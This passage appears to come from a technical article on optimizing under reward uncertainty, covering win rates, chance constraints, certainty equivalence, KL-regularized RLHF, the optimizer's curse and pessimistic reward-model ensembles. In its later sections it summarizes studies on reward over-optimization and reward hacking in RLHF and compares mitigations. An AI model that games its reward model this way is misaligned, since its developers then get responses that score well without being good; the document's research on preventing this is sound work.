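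Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, handle this by starting with a deterministic policy, changing it to give every action some probability, and then gradually adjusting those probabilities. At each adjustment, they draw new transition models from the posterior, calculate the policy's return under each, and shift the probabilities in the direction that raises the average return. Their method helped most on problems with little data and high uncertainty. They also applied it to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

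An earlier method, from *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010), uses a second-order approximation to the posterior-expected return. Valdettaro and Faisal note that the approximation works only if the posterior is narrow, as the machine example illustrates.

### Win rates

People sometimes judge a policy by how often they prefer its results to a rival's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a win is a logistic function of the difference in reward. This function is nonlinear, so the mean reward doesn't determine the average probability of a win.

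Suppose the rival's result has reward 0. Option A has reward 1 for certain, and option B has reward 4 or −1 with equal probability. B has the higher mean reward, 1.5 against 1, but A wins 73% of the time and B only 63%, the average of 98% and 27%. Raising the reward from 1 to 4 adds only 25 percentage points to the win rate, because an option with reward 1 already wins most of the time, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts 46.

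A win-rate objective can also favour gambling. If the rival's reward is 3, A wins 12% of the time and B wins 37%. Even if B's bad outcome were −3 instead of −1, which would lower its mean reward to 0.5, B would still win more often than A. The logistic curve bends downwards when the option is ahead of its rival and upwards when it is behind, so the same agent appears risk-averse against one rival and risk-seeking against another. When all possible reward differences are small, the curve is close to a straight line, and the mean reward gives nearly the right ranking.

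The agent can still average over its uncertainty if it averages preference probabilities. The overall win rate against a fixed rival is a weighted sum of the probabilities that people prefer each of the agent's results to each of the rival's. Because the win rate is linear in these probabilities, the agent can replace them with their posterior means.

The mean preference probabilities may not correspond to any reward function. Suppose three hypotheses about the rewards of x, y and z are equally likely.

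| Hypothesis | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

All three options have a mean reward of 2, so R̄ ranks them equally. But x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each with probability 59%. No single reward function can produce this cycle under Bradley–Terry, because it would have to rank x above y, y above z, and z above x. The best option depends on the rival. An agent that doesn't know which of the three it will face can guarantee a 50% win rate only by choosing among them uniformly at random.

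### Limits on cost

A designer may want an agent to collect reward while keeping some cost, such as damage or fuel, below a limit d. The cost function C may be uncertain too. If the limit applies to expected cost, the theorem covers it, because E[J(π; C)] = J(π; C̄), where C̄ is the posterior-mean cost function. The agent's problem becomes

maximize J(π; R̄) subject to J(π; C̄) ≤ d

Any correlation between reward and cost is harmless here, since the agent averages each separately.

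A limit on the probability of exceeding a cost depends on more than the mean cost C̄. Suppose a delivery robot's route crosses two lawns, and each owner has a 50% chance of objecting. If the cost is the number of owners who object, the mean cost is 0.5 for each lawn and 1 for the route. If the owners always disagree with each other, exactly one of them will object. If they always agree, there is a 50% chance that both will object and a 50% chance that neither will. A rule that allows at most a 60% chance of any objection therefore forbids the route in the first case and permits it in the second, even though C̄ is the same in both.

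Such a rule, called a chance constraint, can also be more permissive than a limit on the mean. Suppose an action costs 20,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Its mean cost is 200, so it breaks a limit of 100 on the mean, but it satisfies a rule that the probability of the cost exceeding 100 must be at most 5%. The rule would permit the action even if the rare cost were 20 million.

If the cost is linear in features and its weights have a Gaussian posterior, the chance constraint has a simple form. The cost of a policy is then Gaussian, and Petrik and colleagues give the standard formula for its quantiles, the mean plus a multiple z of the standard deviation. The constraint becomes

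c̄·μ(π) + z·s(π) ≤ d

Here c̄ is the vector of mean cost weights, s(π) is the standard deviation of the policy's expected cost, and z is 1.645 for a limit of 5%. With d = 100, a policy with a mean cost of 60 is acceptable only if its standard deviation is at most 24.3. So the standard deviation affects the choice of policy even when the agent's objective is an ordinary mean.

Limits on regret are harder to handle than limits on cost, because the reward of the best action is a maximum over several uncertain rewards. Such a maximum is generally not Gaussian even if each reward is, so Petrik and colleagues minimize upper bounds on the regret instead of an exact quantile. One can also draw samples from the posterior and check how often a policy exceeds the limit. Petrik and colleagues note that this is simple and often works well, but needs many samples when the required confidence is high.

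A designer can also maximize the return that a policy achieves with, say, 95% confidence. Delage and Mannor studied this percentile criterion for uncertain rewards and transitions, and found that some versions can be solved efficiently while others are intractable. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the criterion as a form of aversion to epistemic risk.

### A test for linearity

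An agent can replace an unknown quantity u with its mean if, for every fixed policy π, its objective F(π; u) is linear in u, apart from a possible constant, because then E[F(π; u)] = F(π; E[u]). Otherwise, F may be linear in some other quantity that the agent can average instead.

| Objective or limit | Unknown | Linear in the unknown? | What to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Reward function | Yes | Reward function |
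| Expected return | Transition probabilities | No | Feature expectations of each policy |
| Win rate against a fixed rival | Reward function | No | Preference probabilities |
| Limit on expected cost | Cost function | Yes | Cost function |
| Limit on the chance of a high cost | Cost function | No | Whether each policy exceeds the limit (1 or 0) |

The equivalence requires the objective to be linear in whatever the agent averages. It can therefore fail if the reward is nonlinear in its parameters and the agent averages the parameters instead of the rewards, or if the agent maximizes a concave utility or CVaR. It can also fail if the agent learns about the reward as it acts, because the return of a policy that responds to evidence about the reward is no longer linear in the reward function.

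The test is slightly stricter than necessary, because a nonlinear term doesn't change which policy is best if it is the same for every policy. Suppose a firm chooses its output x before it knows demand u, and its loss is (x − u)² = x² − 2xu + u². The u² term is nonlinear but doesn't depend on x, and the rest is linear in u. If demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability, the firm should produce 100, just as it would if demand were certain to be 100, although its expected loss is 400 instead of zero.

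Economists and control engineers call this property certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 proved it for planning over several periods with a quadratic objective, linear dynamics and random disturbances that the planner can't influence. In each period, the planner can replace future disturbances with their means, given what the planner knows so far. The result holds even though the planner learns between periods, because the planner's decisions don't affect what can be learned about the disturbances.

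Certainty equivalence fails if the unknown quantity multiplies the decision. Suppose a heater set to x raises the temperature by bx, the target is a rise of 1, and the loss is (bx − 1)². If b is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the expected loss is (x − 1)² + 0.25x², which is lowest at x = 0.8, whereas replacing b with its mean of 1 would give x = 1. Uncertainty about the heater's strength lowers the best setting, even though the objective has no separate penalty for risk.

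Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas study a one-step problem that is closer to the theorem about rewards. A decision-maker predicts a vector of costs, such as the travel time on each road, and then chooses the option with the lowest total. The total is linear in the costs, so the mean travel times are enough to find the route with the lowest expected time. Elmachtoub and Grigas argue for judging predictions by the decisions they lead to as well as by their accuracy. Suppose two routes take 20 and 22 minutes. A forecast of 21.1 and 21 minutes is much more accurate than a forecast of 10 and 12, but a decision-maker would choose the slower route with the first forecast and the faster route with the second.

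Even knowing the mean times exactly is not enough if the driver has a deadline. Suppose one route always takes 20 minutes and another takes 14 or 28 with equal probability. The first has the lower mean, but a driver whose train leaves in 15 minutes should take the second.

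## What follows for language models trained on human preferences?

The usual objective for training a language model on human preferences has a nonlinear term, but the reward doesn't appear in that term, so the posterior mean is still enough. A language model gives a probability π(y) to each possible response y to a prompt, which makes it a policy that acts once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. They then train the language model to maximize

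Σ π(y)R(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The sum runs over all responses, and π_ref is a reference model, typically the language model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when π equals π_ref and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model and is unrelated to the β that measured an expert's reliability. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is most accurate for responses like those that people compared.

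### Why the mean is still enough

If the reward is uncertain, we average the objective over the posterior. The divergence is the same for every candidate reward function, so the average leaves it unchanged and only R turns into R̄:

Σ π(y)R̄(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R̄(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(R̄(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the mean reward gives R̄(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

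β log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*, where it is zero, so the best policy is π\* and its value is β log Z. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses the same form of the objective. Dymetman derives the optimum from one short identity in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). He traces this type of solution to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and writes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

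Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with equal reference probabilities, and β = 1. Under one hypothesis their rewards are 4 and 0, and under the other they are 0 and 2. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the mean rewards are 2 and 1, so the best policy gives the first response a probability of e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73.

### Geometric and arithmetic mixing

Let πᵢ be the best policy if hypothesis i is known to be true, and let pᵢ be the probability of that hypothesis. Each πᵢ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(Rᵢ(y)/β). Raising each πᵢ(y) to the power pᵢ and multiplying the results averages the rewards in the exponent, so the product is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R̄(y)/β). The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the geometric mean of the policies πᵢ, weighted by the probabilities pᵢ and rescaled to sum to one.

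A developer might instead draw a hypothesis at random and use the best policy for it. Over many draws, this gives the arithmetic mean of the πᵢ. In the example, the first response has a probability of 0.98 under one hypothesis's best policy and 0.12 under the other's, so the arithmetic mixture gives it 0.55. The mixture's value is 0.07 lower than the value of the best policy for the posterior-mean reward. Drawing a hypothesis can still make sense for exploration, as in bandit problems, but not once the model has stopped learning.

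The two kinds of mixing differ most when one hypothesis predicts a catastrophe. Suppose the action in the earlier example, worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, is a response, and the alternative is a refusal worth 0. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the arithmetic mixture gives the risky response 66%, because the response has a higher reward than refusal with probability 0.9. The geometric mean gives it about 0.01%. If the rewards are instead −1 and +100, the arithmetic mixture gives the response 34% and the geometric mean gives it 99.99%.

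The geometric mean also gives the value of learning which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis i is true, a policy π falls short of the best attainable value by β·KL(π‖πᵢ), so the best policy under uncertainty minimizes the average of these divergences. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the identity

Σ pᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ) = KL(π‖π\*) − log Σ π₁(y)^p₁·π₂(y)^p₂·…

where π\* is the rescaled geometric mean and the second sum runs over responses. The first term on the right is zero for the best policy. The remainder, multiplied by β, is the average loss from not knowing the reward. In the example, the sum is √(0.98 × 0.12) + √(0.02 × 0.88), or 0.47, and −log 0.47 is 0.76. Learning the true reward before training is therefore worth 0.76.

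Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward. If several DPO models represent the posterior, the policy for their average reward comes from averaging their log-probabilities for each complete response and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Rescaling at every word instead gives a different policy, because it leaves out how much the models' probabilities will differ over the rest of the response.

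### The size of the mean

Maximizing R̄ alone requires knowing only which response has the highest mean reward. With the KL penalty, the best policy also depends on how much the mean rewards differ. If two responses have equal reference probabilities and their mean rewards differ by d, the best policy favours the better one at odds of exp(d/β). With β = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives the better response only 52% of the pair's combined probability. Multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. Multiplying the rewards alone by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt still doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in the division by Z.

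A posterior centred on zero therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model. Suppose the first response is better than the second by 5 or worse by 5, with equal probability. The mean difference is zero, so the policy keeps its reference probabilities, although it would give the better response a probability of 99% if the true difference were known. This happens without any risk aversion, because the policy depends on the mean and not on the spread. If the difference is instead 10 or −4, again with equal probability, the mean is 3 and the policy gives the first response a probability of 95%, as it would if the difference were certainly 3.

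Evidence then moves the policy away from the reference. In the earlier example with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 3, one comparison raised the posterior mean of the reward difference from 0 to 2.07 and the posterior mode to 1.56. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the response the person preferred gets a probability of 89% under the mean and 83% under the mode. Developers who use the mode would get a different policy, even though both estimates rank the responses the same way.

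### The optimizer's curse

In practice, a reward model is often a single best fit to the data, and training searches for responses that it scores highly. This can lead to the bias that Mannor and colleagues warned about, in which the option with the highest estimate looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

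The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. Because of a simulation error, the original paper understated how much of the effect remains as the differences grow. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart, instead of 0.22 and 0.05.

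As before, correct posterior means remove the disappointment on average, even for the winner, because they already account for all the data the agent used to choose it. This average is over all the worlds that the prior allows. In a world where all three options are worth 0, the winner's correct posterior mean is still too high, but in other worlds it is too low by enough to compensate.

A risk-neutral agent already discounts high but unreliable estimates, because taking the posterior mean moves noisy estimates towards the prior mean. Suppose true values have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate V with Gaussian error of standard deviation s then gives a posterior mean of V/(1 + s²). If one option has an estimate of 3 with s = 3, and another has an estimate of 1 with s = 0.5, their posterior means are 0.3 and 0.8. The agent should therefore choose the second option,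 even though its estimate is lower.

Subtracting a further penalty for uncertainty needs another reason, either aversion to risk, which would justify the penalty even for a perfect posterior, or the possibility that the posterior is wrong. Suppose the agent in the example thinks that s is 1 for the first option when it is really 3. It calculates a posterior mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, while the correct figures are 0.3 and 0.95. Its mean is too high and its posterior too narrow, and subtracting 1.7 of its standard deviations would correct the mean. If the estimate were −3 instead, the agent's posterior mean of −1.5 would already be too low and the penalty would make it worse, but this does less harm because the agent would rarely choose that option.

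Better data about the size of the errors would remove one reason for a penalty, the need to correct the posterior, but not the other, an aversion to risk. A posterior that is too narrow but has the right mean doesn't harm a risk-neutral agent that won't learn more about the reward, so such an agent needs a penalty only if errors in the spread come with errors in the mean.

The posterior can also be wrong in ways that routine checks don't detect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which past treatments were assigned at random and a model of the wrong form is accurate on past data and well calibrated. The treatment that looks best has no benefit, even though the analysts evaluate their choice on separate data, because the model is much less accurate for that treatment than for those in the data. A similar problem arises when training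 moves a language model towards responses unlike any that people compared.

A correction for the winner's curse also depends on its prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, designed for online experiments at Meta, that adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, since estimating the winner's value accurately and minimizing regret are separate aims.

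### Averaged and pessimistic reward models

Developers who use an ensemble of reward models can average the models' rewards for each response, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The reason for taking the lowest, given in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), is that a single model that doesn't overestimate a response is enough to prevent over-optimization. A penalty for uncertainty can also help after training, when a system generates several responses and keeps one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the response with the highest reward minus a multiple of an uncertainty estimate.

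Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula. They give each response the reward

−β log E[ exp(−R(y)/β) ]

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by changing the posterior, if it is minimizing the average reward plus β times the divergence between the new posterior and the old one. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest reward as β approaches zero. For a Gaussian posterior, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two needn't be equal.

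They also derive an optimistic rule, β log E[exp(R(y)/β)], by treating the choice of a response as inference. They assume that a response "succeeds" with probability proportional to exp(R(y)/β), and ask which response is likely given success. Success is also evidence about the reward function, so hypotheses under which rewards are higher become more probable. An agent that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty doesn't update its beliefs this way, and should use R̄. The table applies each rule to the example with rewards (4, 0) or (0, 2).

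| Rule | Reward of first response | Reward of second response | Probability of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic formula | 3.33 | 1.43 | 0.87 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pessimistic formula | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Taking the lowest reward across hypotheses requires a common reference point, as worst-case planning did in Lavaland, and preference comparisons don't provide one. If we add 3 to both rewards under the second hypothesis, using the mean still gives the first response a probability of 0.73. But the lowest rewards become 3 and 0, so using them raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.95. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with this by adjusting each model's rewards before taking the lowest, subtracting an average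 over other responses to the same prompt.

Experiments don't show a consistent advantage for pessimism. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a variance-penalized ensemble with a single reward model on two tasks, summarizing posts and following the varied instructions in the AlpacaFarm benchmark. A stronger model stood in for people, supplying the preferences and judging the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that this judge preferred to a human-written reference.

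| Task and language model | Before RLHF | Single reward model | Penalized ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The penalized ensemble did worse than the single reward model on all the summaries and better on AlpacaFarm. There, training against the single reward model made the language models worse than they were at the start, while training against the ensemble roughly preserved their quality. The ensemble's three models were smaller than the single one, to keep the total size similar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Several of the ensemble's results also come from one training run.

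Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the aggregation rules. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The answer selected was correct in 10.0% of cases with the plain average and in 10.8% with either the lowest score or an uncertainty penalty, a difference well within the margin of error. The language model rarely solved a problem, so this test could have missed a moderate difference between the rules. In a comparison of ensemble sizes, using all five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

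Afrin and Shihab also explain why penalties based on disagreement can fail. If all the models overrate a response by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the error and the models don't disagree about it. Their scores are what they would be if the response were that much better, so no calculation from the scores alone can detect the problem. A penalty on disagreement therefore corrects a wrong posterior only where the models make different mistakes. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models reduced the error only about as much as one and a half independent models would have. On this evidence, developers have a good case for averaging several reward models, but not yet for adding a standard penalty on disagreement.

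### When raters disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to them. Even with unlimited data, this function need not recover the raters' average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed this for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity.

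They describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university. Suppose 80% of users prefer a response that leaves the grant out, by 1 unit of utility, and 20% prefer one that mentions it, by 10 units. On average, mentioning it is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if all users choose the response they prefer, the one that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward 1.39 units lower. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, a model trained on that reward would mention the grant 20% of the time, while one trained on the average utility would mention it 77% of the time. If each user's answers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response that mentions the grant wins 42% of comparisons,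 so the fit still gives it the lower reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses and the compared pairs are picked at random, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. Like a win-rate objective, Borda count averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. It is equivalent to a well-known voting rule under which raters can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

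The running example shows how this distorts the size of the reward as well. Suppose the two hypotheses are two equally large groups of raters, one with rewards (4, 0) and the other with (0, 2). If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins 98% of comparisons in one group and 12% in the other, or 55% overall. The fitted difference is then 0.20, although the average difference is 1. A language model trained on this fit with β = 1 gives the first response a probability of 0.55, which is the arithmetic mixture of the groups' preferred policies. The policy that is best for their average reward is instead the geometric mean.

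Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average utility if the raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. However, this result covers only the ranking, and the KL-regularized policy also depends on the size of the differences. They also show that no method can always recover even the ranking if each comparison reveals only which response a rater prefers. For example, if mentioning the grant were worth 2 units to low-income students instead of 10, those students would give the same answers, but leaving it out would have the higher average utility, by 0.4. Recording who gave each answer would let developers fit a reward function for each rater and average those functions, if they could put different people's rewards on a common scale.

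As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response. They used a data set in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested whether the models preferred harmful responses to prompts designed to elicit them. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts. One of the new models preferred it for 32% when ranking responses by their mean utility, but for 13% when ranking them by the lowest 1% of the distribution. The new model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either ranking, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The spread in the predicted utilities comes from differences between the raters' criteria, so more data would not narrow it the way more data narrows a posterior.

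*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that a separate distribution for each response still doesn't show which raters agree with each other. Suppose half the raters like one piece of advice and half like another. A chatbot that gives both earns the same average reward whether these are the same raters or two separate halves. In the first case it pleases half its users twice and the rest not at all, while in the second it pleases everyone once.
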